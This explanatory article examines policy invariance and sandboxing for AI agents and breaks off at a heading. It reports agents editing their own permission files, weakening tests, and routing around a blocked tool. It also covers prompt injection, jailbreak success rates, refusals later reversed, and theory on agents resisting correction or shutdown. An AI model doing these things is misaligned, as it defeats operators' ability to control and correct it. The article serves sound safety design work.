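# Policy invariance and sandboxing of AI agents

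## What is held fixed and what is confined

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned system, that acts through tools over many steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one. It reads and edits files, runs commands, fetches web pages and uses credentials. The rules that govern it, such as which folders it may touch and which commands need approval, are often files on the computer where it works, so an agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own rules. Policy invariance addresses this problem by keeping the agent's way of choosing actions, or the rules that bind it, the same while it works, and sandboxing does so by limiting what its actions can reach.

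### Model, harness and workspace

A language model maps one text, its context, to another, and cannot touch a file on its own. The software around it, called the harness, calls the model, carries out its tool requests and keeps its state. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Programmers also use "harness" for software that runs tests or benchmarks. To separate the senses, Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, set four conditions for an agent harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and alter an environment, manage what enters the model's context, and have at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A prompt asking the model to stay inside one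 folder does not meet the last condition, because it relies on the model to comply.

A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent's workspace is a folder that holds the faulty source code, the test that fails because of the fault, a permissions file that lists the commands and folders the agent may use, and an access token, a secret string that lets its holder publish changes to the company's shared code. The job requires write access only to the source code, but if the agent runs under the developer's own account with no further limits, it can write to everything in the folder. It could then make the test pass either by fixing the fault or by weakening the test. An agent's authority is the set of effects that it is both permitted and able to cause. Here, the permissions file determines what the agent is permitted to do, and the token adds to what it is able to do.

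Agents are often given broad authority. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and concluded that by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit that authority at the agent's boundary but don't create a second privilege level inside the agent.

### Two meanings of "policy"

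In decision theory, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in computer security it is a set of permissions and prohibitions. An agent has both, and either can change while the other stays fixed.

The decision policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. The agent takes action a next with probability π(a | h), where h is everything it has seen. The governing rules, R, are the permissions, prohibitions and instructions that an operator sets for the agent. Policy invariance can apply to either the decision policy or the governing rules. Invariance of the decision policy means πₜ = π₀ at every step t, so the same history would lead to the same probabilities at the end of the work as at the start. Invariance of the governing rules means Rₜ = R₀ unless the operator changes them. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its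 own later decision policy, goals, software or governing rules, so it can break one kind of invariance without breaking the other.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a design in which π stays constant and R evolves. The agent writes new operating instructions for itself, and the harness keeps a revision only after it passes an evidence check. The agent cannot use its tools to edit the evaluator, the gate, the stock of past cases or the record of approvals. Its behaviour still changes, because the new instructions enter the context and so become part of h, the input to π. A constant π is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do in the future. *Layered Mutability* (2026) gives the example of a file in which a persistent agent describes itself. If the harness loads that file into every interaction, an edit to it may alter the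 agent's behaviour at once. The boundary between π and its input is partly a convention, and someone who counts the standing instructions as part of the agent will call the same edit a change of π.

The opposite arrangement freezes R and lets π change. In *Governable Individuals* (2026), an embodied agent's weights, skills and memory may all change as it keeps learning, but a monitor checks the effect of every proposed action against a fixed boundary that only a modification signed by the operator can move. *Governed Individuation* (2026) also freezes the rules and gives them a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the content does, so anyone can check for changes by recomputing it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states the requirement behind such designs, that a learning process must not be able to revise the hard constraints that govern it.

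Both cases can arise in the developer's workspace. If the agent adds a line to the permissions file, it changes R but not π. If the company retrains the model on recent sessions, π changes while the permissions file and its digest stay the same.

In reinforcement learning, "policy invariance" has an unrelated meaning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. The theorem has no bearing on whether a working agent can rewrite its rules.

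### Where the rules live

The rules that govern an agent are rarely all in one place. Some are tendencies that training has put into the model's weights. Others are in the system prompt, the text that the harness places before the user's request, or in memory, the notes that the harness reloads in later sessions. There may also be a policy engine, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each requested action according to written rules. The evaluator, the tests or scoring program that decides whether the work succeeded, is also included because it determines what the agent is in effect working towards.

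| Place | Who can normally write to it | What a change there does |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer of the model; an operator who fine-tunes it | Changes π in every session that uses those weights |
| System prompt | The maker of the harness and the operator | Changes the instructions in the model's input, and enforces nothing by itself |
| Memory | The user and, in many products, the agent | Adds or removes instructions in later sessions |
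| Harness code | The maker of the harness; also the agent, if its account can write to the installation | Can alter or remove any check that the harness performs |
| Permission files | The user or an administrator; also the agent, unless something prevents it | Widens or narrows what the harness will carry out, once it reads the file again |
| External policy engine | The operator, through a channel closed to the agent | Changes which requested actions go ahead, whatever the model proposes |
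| Evaluator | Whoever wrote the tests; also the agent, if they lie in its workspace | Changes what counts as success, so that faulty work may pass |

Li and colleagues checked some of these entries on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent had written to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and deleting the file left a copy in the session's transcript. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, though the experiment did not show that the products then adopted the new settings.

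The harness has its own row because much of an agent's behavior comes from it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, notes that changes to the harness can improve performance without changes to the underlying model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists permissions and sandboxing among the harness's functions, so an agent that can edit its harness may be able to edit its own restraints.

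*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a safety rule cannot be unconditionally protected if it is stored where the agent can write. The argument starts from a theorem that, for any region of a self-modifying program's source, including one that holds a safety rule, some workable sequence of changes rewrites that region. Adding an evaluator that vetoes changes to the rule does not guarantee its preservation, because the evaluator's code is also part of the source and the program can rewrite it first. Unconditional preservation therefore requires a boundary outside the program's write access, in hardware, in a separate runtime or in an institution. The theorem shows that such a sequence of changes exists, but not how likely a given agent is to follow it, and it does not apply to files that the operating system already prevents the program from changing.

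### Sandbox, monitor and trusted base

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Containers and virtual machines are common forms of isolation. For the coding agent, a sandbox might expose the source code and the test, make the permissions file read-only, and exclude the token and network access. The agent then cannot publish anything, but it can still weaken the test, because the test is inside the sandbox. Li and colleagues make this limit a central complaint. They found that existing defences cluster at the boundary between agent and host and leave the interior unchanged.

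The idea of checking each action separately goes back to the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that the threat was a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Later accounts often list four because they separate "always invoked" (the check runs every time) from "non-bypassable" (there is no way around the check).

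Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but it did not enforce this limit while the operating system was doing work on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself is considered the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could verify.

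Li and colleagues judge that a rule in a system prompt fails all three of Anderson's requirements, because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can establish beforehand how a neural network will respond. They judge that host sandboxes meet all three. They based these grades on an analysis of designs and report no attack success rates.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on a trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anderson observed that if a system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of this base and must meet its standards. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy engine whose core has properties proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and whose rules tool responses cannot change. The trusted parts still include the Python code that forwards each call,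 the declarations about data sources, the scanners, the external tools and the human reviewers, but not the language model. The core confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but it does not check whether the reviewer judged well. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly proves that, whatever actions the model proposes, the run that the monitor allows satisfies the written rules, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect and receives a correct description of it.

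### The confinement problem

A program can leak information that access controls allow it to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, a service, on private data. The service can read only what the customer gives it, but it may pass that data on to the service's owner. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as a temporary file, that an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that must exist, such as the bill for the service, whose amount can encode a message. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine.

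Total isolation would solve the problem, but it would prevent the program from calling any other program, including the operating system, which Lampson judged quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the other is also confined or the customer trusts it. The operating system therefore becomes part of the trusted base. Under his masking rule, the caller determines what the program puts into both legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this for the covert ones. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

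A coding agent fits these rules badly. Lampson assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, but an agent with a notes file does. The repaired source code is also a legitimate channel, and closing it would prevent the agent from doing its job. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a claim that an agent is confined means little without a list of the channels covered.

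### Four reasons for a changed rule

Suppose the developer returns to find that the permissions file allows more than it did in the morning. The developer can't tell why from the file alone, and which defence would have helped depends on the reason. Anderson complained that the commercial systems of 1972 had controls suited to containing accidents and errors but not deliberate attacks, which their designers had never considered.

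The agent may have removed a restriction by accident while tidying the configuration or restoring an older version of the file. A read-only copy would have prevented that.

Another possible cause is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a comment in a downloaded library, steer it away from what its operator asked. Li and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy" of older security research, a program that holds a user's authority and is tricked by untrusted input into misusing it. The attacker pursues their own aim with the user's authority, so the remedy has to keep outside text from authorising an action.

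The pressure to complete a task can lead an agent to break a rule even without an attacker. Suppose the permissions file blocks a command that the repair seems to need, and breaking the rule is the quickest way to get the test to pass. Li and colleagues saw a similar but milder case when they tested writes outside the workspace. In all five runs of Gemini CLI with a real model, the agent completed the write through a different tool, in four of them after its file tool had blocked the write. Five runs with a single model show that this happens, but are too few to estimate how often. The writes got through because the check covered one tool but not the other.

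The remaining possibility is that the agent has its own goal, which outlasts the task and would be easier to pursue under looser rules. Such an agent might change the file if nothing prevented it, and might have reason to conceal the edit, so a barrier that stops mistakes and shortcuts could fail to stop it. Decision theory addresses whether a rational agent would have reason to change itself in this way.

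## Whether a rational agent would change its own policy

An agent that pursues a goal has a reason not to change it. If a chess program rewrites itself to pursue something other than winning, it will win fewer games, which is worse by its current goal. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the system wants it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

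The argument gives an agent no reason to avoid other changes. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro added that a faster algorithm or a better way of learning benefits a system for the rest of its existence. A capable system would therefore try to improve its own software, but it would study itself closely first, because an edit that accidentally changed its goal would do harm for just as long.

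Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine. A utility function may refer to itself, as when it rewards a system for holding a different one. Storing it may take so much space that the system gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. A system in a conflict may also gain by adding a preference for revenge, even when revenge would harm the system itself, and letting its opponents see it, since that deters them. Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting. The third makes goal preservation a less reliable prediction wherever several agents can threaten one another.

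### Proofs that a rewrite pays

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one routine that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function. If the search proves that switching to a particular new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine runs the new program.

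If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues searching, so the comparison already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber derived from this that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

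The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Self-improving systems built since then mostly test their rewrites instead of proving anything about them.

The proof requirement doesn't preserve the decision policy either. Schmidhuber gave the example of an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever as quickly as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because a simpler program gets more reward.

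Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) gives a short proof that an agent would keep its policy. In its setting, a policy takes the history so far and returns both an action and the policy to use next, and the agent always picks the pair with the highest value. Suppose a different policy were strictly better than the agent's own at some point. Then, after at least one possible observation, that policy's next choice would have to be strictly better than the agent's. This is impossible because the agent's choice is by definition the best one available, so the agent never switches.

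The proof assumes that the discount on future utility is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. The second assumption excludes outside attackers. The third means that the agent keeps its current policy when another is equally good, so the proof does not cover agents that break ties differently.

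### Choosing an act and a successor

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the rule about ties and looked for cases where the argument for goal preservation fails. In their model every action is a pair, aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world at step t and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will use at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses πₜ₊₁ = πₜ. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, which determines its later policy.

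After each action the environment returns a percept, which may include a reward. The agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and multiplies utility k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Its utility function and its beliefs about the world depend only on acts and percepts, so self-modification brings no reward or penalty of its own.

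The model is designed to overstate the agent's powers, letting the agent make any available modification at any step. If an agent with that much freedom declines to harm itself, a less capable one built the same way will decline too. Ordinary learning does not count as modification, because a policy takes the whole history as input. A program that improves by a fixed learning rule therefore follows one policy throughout.

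Everitt and colleagues use the running example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of an action, and they define three ways of doing so.

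A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their current utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep determining its actions however it modifies itself, whereas a realistic agent predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the unmodified agent earns 0.6 per step, so its future is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that changing its utility function to "always 1" makes the agent indifferent to how the game goes, so that it plays badly and earns only 0.1 per step from the next step on, measured by the original utility function.

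The hedonistic agent values the change at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because its new utility function will award the maximum at every step. This is more than the 6 it expects without the change, so it modifies itself. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as before, so it values both options at 6 and is indifferent. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for every later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5. This is less than 6, so it declines.

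| Agent | Value of an action | Value of changing | Value of not changing | Main risk according to Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | 10 | 6 | It comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γV(π)] | 6 | 6 | It damages itself |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | 1.5 | 6 | It resists modification |

In the formulas, E is the average over possible percepts and V(π) is the value of what follows if policy π chooses the later actions.

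### The three theorems

By Theorem 14, a policy is optimal for the hedonistic agent if it keeps installing the constant utility function, because it then reaches the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), whatever else it does. Everitt and colleagues note that this holds even if the agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour, because it still judges by the utility function it is about to acquire. After the change, the agent may act only to stop anyone from reversing it, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off. The paper leaves open when each of these happens.

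According to Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in the modification they make have the same value for an ignorant agent, because πₜ₊₁ does not appear in the agent's formula in the table. The agent is indifferent between them, so it may install a policy that performs terribly or run into something that damages its computer. Designers create an agent like this when they treat it as separate from the world it acts on. It has no incentive to change itself, and of the four explanations for the altered permissions file, it best fits the accident.

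Theorem 16 is the positive result. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal for the realistic value function, then at every step t and for every history h that the agent actually produces,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action judged by the original utility function u₁. Whatever policy the agent has moved to by then, its choice is worth exactly as much as the choice the original policy would have made.

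The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the policy in use at step t still chooses optimally by u₁, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some percept. Because the model requires the agent to give every percept a nonzero probability, choosing that successor would lower the expected value, while choosing π₁ would not. An optimal agent rejects the bad successor, so the policy at step t + 1 is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to step t + 2.

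Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues observe that this is also true of ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent between changing its policy and keeping it can always keep it. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

The theorem does not establish policy invariance in the strict sense of πₜ = π₀. It guarantees only that the value of a realistic agent's choices stays the same. The agent may replace its policy any number of times, for instance with a faster program that chooses equally good moves. An operator who compares digests of the agent's code would detect such a replacement even though the agent's choices are no worse.

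### What the realistic agent may still do

The guarantee covers only the path that the agent takes. A later policy may prescribe terrible actions in situations that could arise only if the agent had acted differently, because those situations never affect its score. An inspector who tests a modified agent on invented situations might therefore find bad behaviour that is consistent with the theorem.

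Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what its modifications do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. An agent that does not know a file holds its own instructions is in practice an ignorant agent with respect to that file, even if it reasons realistically about everything else.

A larger gap is that the theorem does not rule out tampering with the agent's inputs. Under Theorem 16, the chess agent has no reason to change u₁, but u₁ is just the reward it receives. If the agent could alter the chessboard program to report the maximum reward at every step, u₁ would assign this a value of 10. Similarly, if the utility function of the coding agent from the previous section counts passing tests, the agent can increase its utility by weakening the tests, without changing the function.

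Hibbard's paper is mainly about this second problem. Ring and Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and had argued that reinforcement-learning agents would use it. Hibbard proposes to solve this by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the present state of a variable in the environment. If it observes the variable without altering its observations, it can predict the state on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it falsifies its observations, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5, so it chooses not to falsify them. Hibbard offers two such examples and no general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world the incentive to keep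 observations accurate disappears once the agent has an accurate model, because it no longer needs to observe the environment.

The results are even less informative about governing rules. They show that an agent would protect its own goal, but a permissions file is not part of that goal unless the designers have written it in. Suppose that the coding agent is realistic and that its utility function counts only completed repairs. Loosening the file would not lower its utility and might let it complete repairs faster, so the agent has a reason to edit the file and no reason to preserve it. Goal preservation in this case works against the operator's rules, because the unchanged goal continues to give the agent a reason to make the edit.

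### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 requires an agent that always picks the best available action, which no real agent does. One might hope that an agent that is nearly perfect would be nearly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this is false for one kind of imperfection. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the action it chooses is never worth more than ε less than the best one. If it can modify itself and meets this standard at the start, then by step t the expected loss from its modifications, compared with acting on the original policy, can be as large as

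min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow exponentially until it reaches its maximum, because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, and the agent tolerates any discounted loss up to ε.

Suppose the chess agent has γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is one per cent of the highest possible total. It considers a new policy that plays normally for 39 steps and earns nothing from step 40 on. At step 40, the lost future reward is worth 6. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 6 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.099, which is less than ε, so the agent may adopt the policy. An agent that cannot replace its policy, and whose choices stay within ε of the best in every situation, would lose at most 0.1 at step 40.

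Tětek and colleagues get a different result for agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too steeply. These agents lose some utility, but being able to self-modify does not increase their worst-case loss, because they avoid changes that they judge would make them worse, and their judgment is nearly right. The bound on the loss also does not grow with time. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is never off by more than 0.01 loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. For an agent whose probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, the bound is about 1.65.

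These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay so fast, or at all. They put a hard limit on the size of each error, whereas a more realistic model might allow large errors but make them rare. They also allow unlimited self-modification and include no way for operators to correct the agent. They leave open whether an agent aware of its own fallibility would be more reluctant to change itself, but note that in their model its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

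Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on the agent's preferences alone. The agent's designers would have to know that it optimizes perfectly, because even a small departure from perfect optimization removes the long-run guarantee. Using something other than the agent's preferences to keep its decision procedure in place prevents one bad choice from determining all the later ones, though it does not make the agent better at choosing.

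### A test with whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this question experimentally on reinforcement-learning agents. They built a suite of small grid environments, each testing one safety property, such as robustness to self-modification. Each environment has a hidden performance score that measures whether the agent behaved as its designers intended.

The self-modification test, Whisky and Gold, uses a six-by-eight grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, describes its scoring. Drinking the whisky earns a reward of 5, which the hidden score subtracts, and randomizes the agent's later actions. An ignorant agent assumes the drink won't affect how it acts later, so it counts only the 5 points. In Theorem 15 the agent had no reason to prefer changing itself, but here the change comes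 with a reward, so an ignorant agent will seek it out.

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and reported that neither solved the suite satisfactorily. These results come from 2017 algorithms on very small maps, so they are little evidence of how a language model would behave if it could read a description of what the whisky does. Agents in the 2026 paper are told only that the cell contains an item worth 5 points, so they have to discover its effect through experience.

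### When the designers want to change the agent

The realistic agent's refusal to modify itself is a problem for its builders if u₁ is wrong and they want to replace it, because the agent will judge the replacement by u₁, just as it judged the constant function. Everitt and colleagues list this conflict with corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, first among the problems of realistic agents.

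Suppose the designers in the chess example notice that the agent wins by stalling until its opponents give up, and they prepare a new utility function that penalizes stalling. After this repair, the agent would earn 0.2 per step as measured by its current utility function. It values accepting the repair at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.4 and keeping its current function at 6. It would therefore give up anything worth less than 3.6 to prevent the repair. Its calculation does not include the benefit to the designers.

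Of the three agents, only the ignorant one would not object to being modified. It wrongly expects to behave the same way whatever anyone does to it, so it would consider repair and sabotage equally harmless. A realistic agent foresees how a modification would affect its present goal, so it avoids damaging itself but would also object to a repair that worked against that goal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot, which can't play chess once someone turns it off, so by its own values it should act strongly to prevent that.

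The gridworld suite tests both sides of this conflict. An agent does well on the self-modification test if it protects its later behaviour. In the off-switch test, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent crosses a grid where one tile may shut it down, and a safe agent is indifferent to the interruption, so it neither disables nor avoids the switch. A realistic agent that values only reaching the other side would pass the first test and fail the second.

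Everitt and colleagues add two cases in which the change is part of the original design. The first comes from proposals to have an agent learn its utility function gradually, from evidence about what people want. If the designers implement this by letting u₁ change over time, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges every later guess by its present one. The second is exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that look inferior in order to learn about them. Exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its tendency to explore and be left with a mistaken picture of the world.

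### Not wanting to change and not being able to

Everitt and colleagues favour agents that do not want to modify themselves, because it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent that did. Omohundro argued in more detail that if changing its code serves a system's goals, the system will treat operating-system barriers around that code as problems to solve. He thought an aversion to editing its own code would also fail, because the system could build a separate agent to run the improved program, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make all its changes there. He considered it hopeless to block every such route and preferred to accept self-improvement and shape the goals that drive it.

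That argument is strongest against a barrier between a capable agent and something it wants. It is weaker when the agent does not want to cross the barrier, and a realistic agent does not want to replace its own goal. Such an agent does want changes that make it more effective, including looser permissions, and its preference for keeping its goal does not prevent those changes. Anyone who wants the governing rules to stay fixed must either write them correctly into the utility function or store them where the agent cannot modify them.

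The two approaches also require different evidence. Designers who rely on an agent not wanting to change must know that it judges the future by its present utility function, that it foresees the effects of its modifications, that it optimizes almost without error over the long run, and that its utility function was right to begin with. Nobody can verify these properties by inspecting a language model's weights, and a language model may have no fixed utility function for the theorem to apply to. Designers who use a barrier need none of this knowledge. They must show that it covers every route to the protected files, which is difficult, but they can examine the routes one by one. A barrier also protects against accidents and prompt injection, which the theorems exclude because they assume that only the agent can modify itself.

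The Gödel machine uses both approaches. Its initial instruction set is a barrier that prevents it from adding a false theorem to a proof or running a rewrite without a proof. But an approved rewrite may replace almost everything, including the proof searcher and the check for a proof, except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. From then on, the safeguard lasts only as long as the machine calculates that it is worth keeping.

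A barrier also makes correction easier than a preference against change does. It can stop the agent from changing its own policy while still allowing updates the operator has signed, whereas the preference applies to changes made by anyone, including the designers. However, an agent that objects to an update could still try to prevent the operator from issuing it.

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that agents intelligent enough to discover unexpected ways of modifying themselves might be some time off. Coding agents that can write to their own settings files can modify themselves without discovering anything unexpected, since they only need to edit a file. Blocking the obvious methods may not be enough for an agent that runs for a long time. Tětek and colleagues suggest that, given enough time, an agent that is part of a complex environment could turn a limited ability to change itself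 into an almost unlimited one.

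## How weights, instructions and memory can change behaviour

The most direct way to keep a language model's decision policy fixed is to store its weights, the numbers that training produced, where neither the agent nor a training process can write to them. The same context then always gives the same probabilities for the next action, so πₜ = π₀ holds in the strict sense, whatever the agent prefers. Last month's test results also still describe the model running today, at least on similar inputs.

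A model with frozen weights can still respond differently to the same prompt, because it usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists "same prompt, different outcomes" among the ways AI systems differ from ordinary software.

### Checking which weights are running

An operator can record a digest of the weights when approving them and compare it with a new digest later to check whether the weights have changed. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a common kind of digest takes up 32 bytes.

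The comparison can be trusted only if the program that makes it can be trusted. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with the tools that check their agents' work. The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox, so they could have replaced a hashing program along with the files it was meant to check. Zarov and colleagues rejected such a check as circular and moved the comparison to a server outside the sandbox. The server still relies on file listings from tools inside the sandbox, and they concede that an agent could defeat it by replacing several tools together, though they had not seen one do so.

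Hardware attestation moves the measurement below any software the agent can reach. A processor that supports it holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next before running it, and the processor keeps a record of these digests. A remote verifier then sends a fresh random number, which the processor signs together with the record. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digests with the approved ones. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old signed response.

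An attestation record covers a model's weights only if the software that loads them also measures them. The measurement must include any adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the main file. The processor, its manufacturer and the loading software become part of the trusted computing base. A valid attestation establishes which model started on which machine, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well.

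### The same weights with different inputs

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, write an agent's response as

y ~ π(· | x, r(x, ℓ)),

where x is the new request, r is what the harness retrieves from memory, and ℓ is the number of past interactions. Freezing the weights fixes π, but r can change after every task. The system prompt, saved skills and documents that the agent looks up enter the context in the same way.

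The harness alone can greatly change how a model behaves. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models on their own with the same models inside harnesses for scientific work. One test used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time on its own and 6% inside a harness called ChemToolAgent, while the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60%. A harness can also make a model refuse more often, as CACTUS did with GPT-5.2, whose refusal rate rose from 10% to 40%. The differences reported here are large, but smaller ones would mean little because each PAIR figure comes from one evaluation of 50 requests.

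An agent's situation can affect its behaviour as much as its software does. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of adherence to safety constraints fell from 0.711 to 0.545 under high pressure to finish a task, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690, with no change to the model. Breaking the constraints made the task easier, as it would for the coding agent whose permissions file blocks a command it needs.

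Outsiders can influence an agent through the text it retrieves. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) describes a survey of agents that maintain computer networks. These agents consult runbooks (written procedures for handling faults), old incident reports and system logs. An attacker who corrupts those records can bias an agent's diagnosis towards a chosen conclusion without changing the model or its tools, and the result looks like an ordinary repair that went wrong.

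### Why a written instruction is not an enforced rule

Operators often respond by adding a rule to the system prompt. In a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies not to rely on such rules. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

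Rittenhouse and Johnson give the example of an agent instructed to show each user only what that user may see. The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but the agent can still read everything, so a user who persuades it to ignore the rule gets the data. Rittenhouse and Johnson would instead apply the user's own permissions when the agent fetches the records. Records the user may not see then never reach the model's context, so no argument can make the model reveal them.

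Rules in a prompt are weak partly because they reach the model through the same channel as hostile text. AWS warns that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data within one context window. A policy engine outside the model avoids this problem because it never interprets the document that contains the attack. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells products that enforce permissions outside the agent, but Li and colleagues reached the same judgment about prompt rules.

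The model's own refusals have the same weakness. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused a malicious request in words and later began to carry it out, often starting with a harmless-looking step such as inspecting a file. The harness did not end the task when a model refused, so it called the model again.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an agent completes a dangerous request after first refusing it. Among runs with an initial refusal, the share in which the agent later completed the request was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A test that ends at the first refusal would count all of these runs as safe.

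### Drift through memory

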